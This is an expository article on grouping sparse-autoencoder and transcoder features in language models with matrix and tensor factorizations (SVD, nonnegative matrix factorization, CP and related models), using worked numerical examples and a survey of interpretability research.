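# Nonnegative Tensor Factorization of Sparse Feature Activations in Language Models

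## What sparse features are and why researchers group them

Nonnegative tensor factorization rewrites a large array of nonnegative numbers as a sum of a few simple patterns. Here the numbers record the activity of sparse features, the small pieces into which researchers break a language model's internal state. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. A single model can have millions of features, too many for anyone to read one at a time, and a behaviour such as refusing a request presumably involves many at once. Researchers therefore look for groups of features, and factorization is one candidate tool for finding them.

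### From an activation vector to sparse features

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. The list passes through a stack of layers, where two kinds of block add to its values. Attention blocks carry information from one token to another, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each token's list separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the list at any layer as the sum of the token's starting values and the output of every block so far. The list for one token at one layer is an activation vector x with d entries, where d is often in the thousands.

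The individual entries of x are hard to interpret, and so are the individual neurons inside an MLP. In the small model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. The directions overlap slightly, but this does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

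A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this. Its encoder turns x into a much longer list f of M numbers, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so no entry of f is ever below zero. The d's are directions in activation space, and together they form the dictionary. Training adjusts the weight matrix W_enc, the offsets b and the directions to make this loss small:

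‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes activations, with λ setting the strength of the penalty, so most entries of f are exactly zero on any given token. Each direction usually has a fixed length of one. Otherwise, training could shrink an activation and lengthen its direction to match, which would lower the penalty without making f sparser.

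Newer designs produce the zeros differently. The SAEs released for Google's Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) zero any activation that doesn't clear a learned threshold. Other designs keep only the k largest activations. In all of these, f is still a long, nonnegative list made up mostly of zeros, and the rest of the subject depends on that property.

A feature is one direction in the dictionary together with its activation on each token. This numerical object may or may not match a concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a concept as a quality that a natural-language description can pick out, and call a feature interpretable when its values track the presence of a single concept. To find out what a feature tracks, researchers examine the tokens on which it activates most strongly, or have another language model do so because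 there are too many features to explain by hand.

An SAE describes what is in the activation vector, but not how the model computed it. The transcoder, a close relative, approximates a step of that computation. It takes the vector that goes into an MLP and learns to predict what comes out, also using a long, sparse, nonnegative list of feature activations. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that the two differ only in the training target, since an SAE learns to reproduce its own input. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output.

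### Why there are so many, and why one concept takes up several

Researchers choose the number of features, M. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a single layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. About 65% of the 34 million never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, so the working dictionary was much smaller. The Gemma 3 dictionaries range from about 16,000 to a million features. Researchers often train a separate dictionary for each layer, which increases the total. Google DeepMind (2024) counted more than 30 million features across its SAEs for two Gemma 2 models, but warned that many probably overlap.

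Researchers use dictionaries with well over d entries because of superposition. If the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, a dictionary with only d entries cannot list them all. But there is no theory of how large the dictionary should be. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would recover some ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a smaller dictionary gives a coarser summary of that set.

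Their best-known example concerns base64, a scheme for writing binary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64 text. With 4,096 features there were three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that decode to readable text. With 16,384 there were many more. This feature splitting can be harmless or even informative, but the general category may disappear. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general, even though that may be what the model's behaviour depends on. The features don't always form a neat tree, since Bricken and colleagues saw them both split and merge as the dictionary grew.

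Feature absorption is harder to spot. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that seems to represent "starts with S". It fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A second feature, specific to "short", fires there instead, and its direction contains some of the "starts with S" direction.

The sparsity penalty rewards merging concepts that occur together into one feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a two-feature example. Let w₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and w₂ the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles, and suppose that the second concept never occurs without the first. On the token "short", the activation vector is w₁ + w₂. A dictionary with one feature per concept needs both features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. If the second direction is replaced with (w₁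 + w₂)/√2, that feature alone, at strength √2, reconstructs the vector perfectly with a penalty of about 1.41. Nothing changes on other words that start with S. The encoder can easily do this if the first feature reads along w₁ − w₂, which gives 1 on ordinary S-words and 0 on "short". The change lowers the loss but makes the dictionary harder to interpret.

Splitting and absorption both affect the record of which features fire. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) models pure splitting as several new features that share the old feature's direction, each taking over its activation on a separate set of inputs. These features never fire on the same token, so a method that looks for co-activation on tokens will miss an obvious group. Counting co-activation across a whole prompt or document can reveal the group. For example, the base64 letter and digit features often appear in the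 same context because a base64 string contains both. Absorption hides the link between "starts with S" and "short" from token-level counts in much the same way.

Besides the number of features, their instability is a reason to group them. Barez and colleagues report that when the same SAE is trained twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features recur, although broader clusters of meaning may be more consistent. If this holds up, claims about a group might be more reliable than claims about any single feature in it.

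### Three things a group could be

People use "higher-level structure" for at least three different things, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

A module is a group of features that behave as one unit, and the usual sign is co-activation. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses the similar term "feature family" for several units that tend to activate together. Showing that a module exists requires features that fire together more often than their separate rates predict. Two unrelated features that each fire on 1% of tokens will both fire on about 100 tokens in every million by chance, so a list of shared tokens proves little without that baseline. The pattern should also hold on text that wasn't used to find it. Near-duplicates of one feature also need to be ruled out, because dictionaries often contain them and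 they fire together simply because they are nearly the same feature.

A circuit is a set of features plus the causal connections through which they carry out a computation. It has arrows, which co-activation does not supply. Two features may fire together in chemistry papers simply because both respond to chemistry, with neither feeding the other. Transcoders help here. For two features in different layers on the same token, Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct contribution of the earlier feature to the later one is

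(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

The first factor depends on the text, while the second depends only on the trained weights and so describes the connection in general. If the second factor is negative, the earlier feature suppresses the later one, so two features in the same circuit may rarely fire together. Other features in a circuit may fire on different tokens, with attention carrying the signal between them. A circuit therefore need not look like a module. Researchers gather evidence for a circuit by finding connections of this kind, then switching off the earlier feature in the real model to see whether the later feature and the model's output change as predicted.

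A behavioural mode is a way of operating that a model enters across many contexts, such as refusing or playing a character. These modes are hard to study with circuit methods. Barez and colleagues note that most such methods explain why the model produced one specific token, and that behaviours which unfold over many tokens remain hard to summarize. To show that a group of features corresponds to a behavioural mode, researchers first need a record of the behaviour that does not come from the features. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) count a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This rule is crude, since it would also count an apology followed by a full answer. The group should then be active when the model refuses to explain lock-picking and when it refuses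 to write malware, and inactive when it discusses locks and software without refusing. If the group is also active in those discussions, it probably tracks dangerous topics. Finally, strengthening or removing the group should change how often the behaviour occurs and leave other behaviour mostly unchanged.

### Components and the three factorizations

A matrix X can record feature activations, with one row per token and one column per feature. The simplest pattern in such a matrix is an outer product a ∘ b, where a is a list with one number per token and b is a list with one number per feature. The entry in row i and column j is aᵢ × bⱼ. Every row is a multiple of b, so the features rise and fall in fixed proportion across tokens. Each such outer product is called a component, and the numbers in a and b are its loadings.

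Here is a small matrix made of two components:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Token 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The first component has token loadings (2, 1, 0, 0) and feature loadings (1, 3, 0). The second has (0, 0, 1, 4) and (0, 1, 2). Feature 2 has nonzero loadings in both components, so it belongs to both groups. A factorization allows this overlap, unlike a method that assigns each feature to exactly one cluster.

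The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of components that add up to it exactly. Here the rank is 2. Real activation records are noisy and have a far higher rank, so researchers pick a small number of components and accept some error.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the matrix as

X = U S Vᵀ

where the columns of U hold the token loadings, the columns of V hold the feature loadings, and the diagonal matrix S holds the size of each component. Keeping only the largest components gives the best approximation of that rank in squared error. But SVD also requires the columns of U, and those of V, to be at right angles to one another, which in general forces some loadings to be negative.

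Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) drops the right angles and forbids the minus signs:

X ≈ W Hᵀ, with no negative entry in W or H

Components can then only add to one another, not cancel. NMF can return the two groups in the table above unchanged, though this does not mean the factorization is unique. Barez and colleagues object that classical NMF does not suit neural network activations, because these can be negative. The objection applies to the raw vector x but not to SAE or transcoder activations, which are never negative.

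With a third axis, such as layers or contexts, the matrix becomes a three-way array, or tensor. The CP decomposition (for "canonical polyadic") extends the same idea:

X ≈ Σᵣ aᵣ ∘ bᵣ ∘ cᵣ

Each component now has three lists of loadings, and the entry at position (i, j, k) is the sum, over components, of the product of the three matching loadings. The rank of a tensor is again the smallest number of components that reproduces it exactly. If all the loadings must be zero or positive, this is nonnegative CP, the most common form of nonnegative tensor factorization. With features, contexts and layers as the axes, a component would group some features with the contexts and layers in which they are active. The model makes the fairly strong assumption that each component's pattern over features and layers is the same in every context and only its strength varies.

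The feature loadings of such a component are a candidate module. Its context loadings might describe a behavioural mode, if they follow a behaviour rather than a topic. Its layer loadings show where the activity is but not which features influence which, so identifying a circuit would require separate causal evidence. The question is whether factorizing a record of which features fire, on which tokens, and in which contexts and layers recovers units that the model uses, and whether nonnegative components succeed where those of SVD fail. Published trials of exactly this combination appear to be scarce or absent, so for now most of the evidence has to come from mathematical proofs and related methods.

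## How feature activations become a matrix or a tensor

An SAE produces one list of activations for each token at each layer. To factorize these lists, a researcher must first arrange them in an array, deciding what a row stands for, how to combine tokens, how to scale each feature and which features to leave out. These choices partly determine which groups a factorization can find.

### Rows, pooling and scaling

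The simplest array has one row per token and one column per feature, so a component groups features that fire on the same tokens. With one row per context, a component can also unite features that never share a token, such as those for base64 letters and digits. The researcher then has to pool each feature's activations, which means reducing them to one number per context. The usual options are the maximum, the sum, or an on/off value that is 1 if the feature fired at all. Here is what each gives for two features in a context of six tokens:

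| | Activations | Maximum | Sum | On/off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature A | 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Feature B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The maximum favours brief, strong activations. In the sum, a weak activation over many tokens can count as much as a strong activation on one token. The sum also grows with the length of the text unless the researcher divides it by the number of tokens.

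Summing has one mathematical advantage. Suppose the token matrix factorizes exactly as X = W Hᵀ, and let P be a matrix with one row per context and a 1 for each token in that context. The sum-pooled matrix is then

PX = (PW)Hᵀ

The feature loadings H are unchanged, and PW is still nonnegative. Maximum and on/off pooling don't have this property. For example, take this matrix of three contexts and three features:

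| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Context 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Context 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The matrix (1, 1, 0) ∘ (1, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 1) ∘ (0, 1, 1) has rank 2. Converting it to on/off values changes the middle entry from 2 to 1, which raises the rank to 3. The two groups overlap in that entry, and on/off values can't record the sum of their contributions. On/off pooling may still be a good choice when a few very large activations would otherwise dominate the fit, but it makes overlapping groups harder to recover.

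Columns with the largest values dominate a squared-error fit, so a common fix is to divide each column by its maximum or its length. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, normalizes columns this way to focus on co-activation instead of magnitude. A feature that fired twice then counts as much as one that fired thousands of times, so it makes sense to drop very rare features first. Rescaling a column in an exact factorization only rescales that feature's loadings, but real factorizations are approximate, so scaling also determines which errors add most to the total and can change the components.

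### Features that fire almost everywhere

Some features aren't sparse. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines a feature as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and reports that many SAEs have a substantial fraction of features that fire on 10% to 50%. If a feature fired independently on 10% of tokens, it would be absent from only about one in 38,000 contexts of 100 tokens. Real firings cluster, so the feature would be absent more often than that, but a column recording whether it fired in each context could still be nearly constant. The feature would then co-occur with nearly every other feature, which gives little information about which features belong together.

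Dense features do not seem to be noise, so there is less reason to delete them. Sun and colleagues removed the directions spanned by an SAE's dense features from the layer 25 activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense features. Removing the directions of the same number of ordinary features did not have this effect, which suggests that the density comes from the model and not from SAE training. Some dense features track how far the text is into a sentence or paragraph, and others are linked to how uncertain the model is about the next token. Many come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so two nonnegative columns record the positive and negative sides of one signed quantity.

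The most awkward cases are dense features in the middle layers that stay on for long stretches and seem to represent the text's current topic. One pair distinguished casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers strengthened such features, the model's output often shifted towards the topic the feature had marked in the same text. A language model judging the output found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it compared them with examples from the same text, but 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. Each component has one loading per feature for all contexts, which assumes that the feature means roughly the same thing everywhere. These features may break that assumption, but someone looking for behavioural modes would also want to keep long-lasting internal states. It is probably sensible to run the factorization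 both with and without these features.

### The size of a real array

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers. A separate SAE with 16,384 features for each layer gives 425,984 features in total. One million tokens then give about 426 billion entries, or 1.7 terabytes at four bytes each.

Nearly all of these values are zero. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained SAEs of this width on one layer of the same model, with an average of 20 active features per token. At that rate, the 26 layers together would have 520 active features per token, about 0.12% of the total. Storing only the nonzero values and their positions takes roughly four gigabytes.

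Pooling the million tokens into 10,000 contexts of 100 tokens cuts the array to 4.3 billion entries but makes it less sparse. Up to 2,000 of a layer's 16,384 features, or about 12%, could be on in a single context.

### Lining up positions and layers

The record covers tokens, features and layers, but applying CP to it as a three-way array requires each index to mean the same thing throughout the array, because CP gives each index on an axis one loading per component. Token positions don't meet this requirement, since the seventh token may be a verb in one text and a bracket in another.

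Features also fail this test if each layer has its own SAE, because the order of features in an SAE is arbitrary. Renumbering the features of the layer 4 SAE, and rearranging its weights to match, gives exactly the same reconstructions. But if each layer is a slice of a three-way array, the renumbering can change the array's rank and its components.

Templated prompts keep positions comparable across prompts. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", a standard test case in circuit research, replacing the names with other one-token names leaves every word in its place, so position 2 always holds the first name. The activations at one layer then form an array of prompts, positions and features. However, the components of this array describe one sentence pattern, whereas a behavioural mode should appear across many kinds of text. Pooling over positions removes the need for templates,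 but an array of contexts, features and layers still needs features that match across layers.

A researcher can avoid matching features across layers by stacking all layers on one feature axis. Feature 12 in layer 3 and feature 12 in layer 4 become two of the 425,984 columns, and a component can include any of them. The result is a matrix, so its factorization lacks the stronger uniqueness guarantees that a third axis can bring. Stacked features still work well with templated prompts, because prompts × positions × stacked features is a three-way array.

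Coupled factorization keeps a separate matrix for each layer but makes the layers share their context loadings:

X_ℓ ≈ C H_ℓᵀ

Without further restrictions, this is the same as stacking, because placing the matrices X_ℓ side by side gives C times the matrices H_ℓᵀ side by side. PARAFAC2, a relative of CP that leaves one axis unaligned, adds a restriction:

X_ℓ ≈ C S_ℓ H_ℓᵀ, with H_ℓᵀH_ℓ the same for every ℓ

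Here S_ℓ is a diagonal matrix that holds the strength of each component in layer ℓ. Each layer has its own feature loadings and can have a different number of features, but any two components must overlap to the same degree in every layer. The same model can be used for texts of different lengths, with contexts in place of layers and token positions as the unaligned axis.

The restriction on overlap is hard to justify for language models, because a component for French and one for legal writing might use separate features in early layers and share several in later ones. Nonnegativity is also harder to impose, because the usual fitting method builds each H_ℓ from a matrix with orthonormal columns, which generally introduces negative loadings. There appear to be no published applications of PARAFAC2 to SAE features, so its usefulness here is untested.

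### One dictionary for every layer

Another way to match features across layers is to train a single dictionary for all layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik et al., 2025) trains one SAE on activation vectors from different layers, treating each vector as a separate training example. Feature 12 then has the same direction in every layer, though its activation can differ between layers, so the activations form the array that CP needs.

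The researchers expected a feature to become active at some layer and remain active in later ones, because each block adds to the vector instead of replacing it. To check, they calculated the share of each feature's activation on a token that fell in each layer, then measured the variance of this distribution across layers. The variance is zero if a feature is active at only one layer. On average, a feature's variance on a single token was only about 1% to 10% of its variance over many tokens. Features were therefore often active at one layer on a given token, but that layer changed from token to token.

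This is bad news for a layer axis. Suppose a feature fires at layer 5 on one token, at layer 6 on another and at layer 7 on a third, always at strength 1. Its record is

| | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rank is 3, so CP needs at least three components to describe one feature. The best single component can reduce the squared error by only a third, for example by predicting a strength of ⅓ in every cell. Pooling over a context might help by averaging over the layers, but Lawson and colleagues also saw that most features were active at only one layer across a short prompt.

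Some of the switching could come from the SAE. It kept only the 32 strongest features for each token and layer, so a feature that fell to 33rd place was set to zero. Differences between the layers' coordinate systems could also cause switching, but the findings were qualitatively similar when the researchers first translated every layer towards the last layer's coordinates. Features were active at more layers in larger models, so switching may be less of a problem in those models.

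A Tucker decomposition is more flexible. As Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, it has a set of loading lists for each axis and a small core array with a weight for every combination of one list from each axis, so one feature group could pair with different layer profiles on different tokens. But without further constraints the decomposition is not unique, because a matching change to the core can undo a change to the loading lists.

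Crosscoders share a dictionary in a different way. A crosscoder reads the vectors x₁, …, x_L from all L layers at once and produces a single list z of feature activations:

z = S(ReLU(E₁ᵀx₁ + … + E_Lᵀx_L + b))

x̂_ℓ = D_ℓ z + b_ℓ

S keeps only the largest activations, and each layer has its own encoder E_ℓ and decoder D_ℓ. Barez and colleagues also describe a causal version, which for a given layer reads only from that layer and earlier ones. In the standard version, z has one value per feature and token, shared across all layers, which removes the layer axis and so solves the matching problem. Multiplying each activation by the length of the feature's decoder vector at each layer would restore the axis. But each feature's layer profile would then be the same on every token, so the third axis would add no new information to a factorization.

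Those decoder lengths are also a poor guide to which layers matter. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers and scored how evenly each feature drew on them, from 1 (a single layer) to 8 (all layers equally). The average score was above 7 when calculated from decoder lengths, but about 2 when they blanked out one layer at a time and measured how much the feature's activation changed.

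Their remedy applies tensor factorization to the crosscoder's weights, not its activations. Factorizing the weights alone did not raise the second score, which roughly doubled only when they also hid random layers during training. This suggests that better dictionaries could make features more consistent across layers, but it doesn't test whether factorizing activations finds useful groups.

### Sparse does not mean low-rank

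Activation records are very sparse, but sparsity alone does not make them suitable for factorization. Sparsity depends on how many entries are nonzero, while rank depends on how much the rows repeat one another. An identity matrix with 16,384 rows and columns has only one nonzero entry per row, yet it has full rank, and a hundred components could account for at most 0.6% of its squared size. A matrix of the same size made of 1,024 constant 16 × 16 blocks along the diagonal has 16 times as many nonzero entries but a rank of only 1,024. If the same number of entries were scattered at random, the rank would almost certainly be close to full. Factorization needs features that repeatedly fire in the same combinations, which would produce a structure similar to these blocks.

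SAE training may remove some of this repetition. As the "short" example showed, the sparsity penalty favours using one feature for concepts that always occur together. The co-occurrence left for a factorization to find is mostly looser, so it takes more components to approximate.

Whether real records look more like the identity or the blocks is an empirical question. One useful measure is the effective rank of ZᵀZ, where Z is the activation matrix and each entry of ZᵀZ measures how strongly two features fire together. Divide each eigenvalue by the total to get shares pᵢ, and the effective rank is

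exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This gives 16,384 for the identity matrix above and 1,024 for the blocks. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) measured effective rank for SAEs trained on vision models. With standard SAEs, it levelled off as they allowed more features to be active at once, and ZᵀZ had strong diagonal blocks. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for text. Effective rank also kept growing steadily with an SAE of their own design, which picks features one at a time, so the amount of low-rank structure depends partly on the SAE.

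Similar measurements for language models are scarce. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that the eigenvalues for SAE features fall off as a power law, but this result appears to concern the feature directions, not which features fire together.

Any such measurement needs a baseline. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), another vision study, shuffles the off-diagonal entries of ZᵀZ, which keeps the distribution of co-activation strengths but assigns them to random pairs. But the shuffled matrix can have negative eigenvalues, which no real set of activations could produce. Shuffling each feature's activations across contexts avoids this and preserves how often each feature fires.

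### Features that depend on one another over time

A token matrix treats its rows as an unordered list, and standard SAEs are trained in much the same way. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that the usual SAE objective amounts to assuming that a feature's activations on different tokens are independent. Language model activations are far from independent, and in the paper's tests the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current activation vector.

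The researchers also split the activations into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, standard SAE activations scored about 0.36 against the slow part and 0.54 against the fast part. When they clustered the tokens of a story by SAE activations, the clusters mostly followed the wording rather than the events. A token-level factorization of the same activations might well group tokens by wording too. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem. In a text spliced together from Latin, a genetics question and a religious work, the strongest features of a standard SAE changed almost from token to token and barely marked the boundaries. Bhalla and colleagues then trained an SAE with an extra penalty that pushes a fifth of its features to stay similar on adjacent tokens, and its features marked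 the boundaries much more clearly.

But ordinary features do persist to some extent. Luo and colleagues found that after a feature fires, the model's activation vector stays aligned with that feature's direction for some time, and for longer in natural documents than in sentences spliced together from different documents. This fits with the flickering that Bhalla and colleagues saw, because the signal can remain in the vector after the feature's activation drops to zero. Feature activations therefore understate how long a signal lasts, which is another reason to pool over contexts.

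Luo and colleagues build a kind of pooling into the SAE. Each feature j has a state h that carries over part of its previous value and adds part of the new activation a:

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t − 1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

Training sets λ_j separately for each feature. At λ = 0.5, the state halves with every token, and at λ = 0.99 it takes about 69 tokens to halve. Most features had states that decay quickly, and a small number had states that decay slowly. Since the states are never negative, they could replace raw activations in a nonnegative factorization, though they have more nonzero entries.

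Persistence also varies with depth. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, counted how many tokens in a row SAE features stayed on in five language models. The typical run grew longer with depth, then levelled off or shrank slightly in the last quarter of the layers. Most of this growth disappeared when they shuffled the tokens within each text, which leaves each feature's firing rate unchanged, so higher firing rates do not explain it.

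This affects comparisons between layers in a pooled array. If every layer has the same number of active features per token, longer runs mean that fewer distinct features appear in each context. On/off pooling would then make the deeper layers look less active, while summing would show the same amount of activity concentrated in fewer features. A component's layer loadings could therefore reflect the pooling method as well as the model.

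Because neighbouring tokens share much of their content, a million tokens from 1,000 documents also provide less evidence than a million independent observations would. If a researcher tests a factorization on randomly chosen tokens, many will come from passages that were also used to fit it, and the components will seem to generalize better than they do. Holding out whole documents for testing avoids this problem.

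## What singular value decomposition finds and where it misleads

SVD is the obvious method to try first on an activation matrix because it is fast and standard, and its only setting is the number of components. Daniel Tan proposed applying it to activations in "Activation Pattern SVD", a short post on the online forum LessWrong in June 2024. He described the post as a thought experiment and gave no results, and there seems to be no published follow-up.

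### The proposal and the replies to it

Tan worried that the texts on which a feature fires most strongly may not be typical, and that the pattern in them can be hard to spot. The proposal uses all of the activations instead. It starts from a matrix X with one row per context and one column per feature. Each entry is the feature's activation on the context's last token, so a feature that fires only earlier in the context counts as absent.

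SVD then approximates X as U S Vᵀ with k components. Tan calls each column of U a prototype, a typical pattern of activation across the contexts. Each feature is a weighted sum of prototypes, and C = S Vᵀ holds the weights. A researcher would have k prototypes to interpret instead of many thousands of features. Tan hoped this would also help with feature splitting, but expected prototypes to be broader than features and so perhaps harder to interpret.

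Tan also conjectured, with less confidence, that the ordinary distance between two columns of C approximates the Jaccard distance between the two features, which is the number of contexts in which exactly one of them fires divided by the number in which at least one does. The conjecture fails in general. If no components are dropped, distances between columns of C equal distances between columns of X. For on/off activations, the squared distance is then the number of contexts in which exactly one feature fires, without the division by the number in which at least one does. Two features that each fire in 1,000 contexts and share 900 of them are about 14 apart, while two features that each fire once, in different contexts, are only 1.4 apart. The Jaccard distances for these two pairs are 0.18 and 1, the opposite order. Dividing each column of X by its length first would correct the order for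 features that fire equally often.

The post drew two comments. In one, the commenter encouraged Tan to try the idea but predicted that U and V would be dense and very hard to interpret. The commenter doubted that such a sparse matrix would have low rank, and suggested a factorization that uses its sparsity and lack of negative entries. The other comment was a request for small examples worked by hand.

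### The best fit, with mixed signs

An SVD with k components has the smallest squared error of any approximation of rank k, so no nonnegative factorization with k components can have a smaller one. The SVD's squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values, which are diagonal entries of S.

But a good fit need not give readable components. Suppose component A has feature loadings (1, 1, 0) and occurs in contexts 1 and 3, while component B has feature loadings (0, 1, 1) and occurs in contexts 2 and 3:

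| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Components present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Context 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | B |
| Context 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | A and B |

The nonzero singular values are 3 and 1, and the SVD amounts to

X = ½ (1, 1, 2) ∘ (1, 2, 1) + ½ (1, −1, 0) ∘ (1, 0, −1)

where each term lists context loadings and then feature loadings. The feature loadings (1, 2, 1) are those of A plus B, or "everything". The loadings (1, 0, −1) are those of A minus B. The fit is perfect, yet neither component is A or B.

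In context 1, the "everything" component predicts 0.5 for feature 3, which is actually inactive, so "A minus B" subtracts 0.5. The negative loading comes from this correction, though it is easy to misread as the model suppressing feature 3. Context 3's loading on "A minus B" is also misleading, because it is zero, just as it would be if neither A nor B were present.

Singular value decomposition normally produces loadings with mixed signs, even when the data are nonnegative. The feature loadings of the largest component are the unit vector v that makes Xv longest. Because X is nonnegative, removing minus signs from v never shortens Xv, so there is always a solution with no negative loadings. In most activation records, a chain of shared contexts connects every pair of features, and then these loadings are all positive. The loadings of every later component must be orthogonal to these, so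 their products with the positive loadings must sum to zero, which requires both positive and negative values.

The exception is a matrix that splits into single-component blocks with no features or contexts in common, which SVD can return unchanged. Even then, if two blocks are equally strong, their singular values are equal and any rotated mixture of them is an equally valid SVD. When singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the data can rotate the components a long way. Real records are unlikely to split like this, because a few features that fire almost everywhere are enough to connect all the contexts. Those features also tend to dominate the largest component.

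Signed components are sometimes appropriate. Some data has meaningful negative values, such as the differences between a model's personas or the gradients of its output. A contrast can also be a single quantity with two ends. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies vectors describing places on the Earth's surface, matches each of the three leading principal components with an SAE feature whose activation correlates with it at 0.69 to 0.83. Each feature covers only one end of its component because activations can't be negative, so the signed component may be the simpler description here.

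A common workaround is to split each component into its positive and negative sides. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, turns 64 principal components into 128 nonnegative features this way. In the small example, splitting "A minus B" would give one feature that fires in context 1 and another in context 2. Neither would fire in context 3, where both A and B are present, so the split removes the minus signs without recovering the groups.

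SVD's guarantee also covers only approximations in which every row uses the same k components. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares PCA with SAEs on raw activation vectors, allowing each method 64 numbers per token besides the largest principal component. On Gemma 2 2B, the next 64 principal components left 52% of the remaining variance unexplained. Choosing the best 64 components separately for each token left 43%, and an SAE left 21%. The SAE did best on all nine models. A factorization with many components, only a few of them active in each context, might likewise fit activation records better than an SVD that uses the same number of components per context.

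The axes that capture the most variance may not be the most useful. Barez and colleagues describe a benchmark in which PCA did worse than most other methods, including SAEs, at both detecting concepts and steering a model's output. They suggest that variance over the whole dataset misses information that matters only in some contexts, and that principal components cannot overlap the way real features do.

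### Can a rotation repair the components?

There is a good reply to all this. In the small example, SVD does find the right plane. Adding its two lists of feature loadings gives (2, 2, 0), which is twice A, and subtracting them gives twice B. Only the directions within the plane are wrong, and choosing new ones doesn't affect the fit. For any rotation matrix R,

U S Vᵀ = (U R)(Rᵀ S Vᵀ)

so a researcher could use SVD to find the space and then rotate to find the components.

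Psychologists have rotated factors since the 1930s, when Louis Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation that produces the most zero loadings. The most popular method is varimax, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958. For columns of length one, it maximises the sum of the fourth powers of the loadings. Rotation doesn't change the sum of squares, so this favours a few large loadings and many small ones.

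Rohe and Zeng (2020) argue in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that the data can favour one rotation over another, even though every rotation fits equally well, as long as the loadings aren't Gaussian (bell-curve). Statisticians had long objected that equal fit made this impossible. Gaussian loadings are the exception because a cloud of independent Gaussian values of equal variance looks the same from every direction, and no other kind of independent values has this property. On a scatter plot, sparse loadings form streaks that run out from the centre, and varimax rotates the axes to line up with them.

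But an ordinary rotation can't recover A and B exactly in the small example. Rotating the two lists of feature loadings by 45 degrees, after scaling each to length one, gives about (0.79, 0.58, −0.21) and (−0.21, 0.58, 0.79). These resemble A and B but still have negative loadings. They can't match because A and B share feature 2 and are 60 degrees apart, while rotated directions stay 90 degrees apart. Varimax also can't single out this angle, since the sum of the loadings' fourth powers is exactly 1 at every angle.

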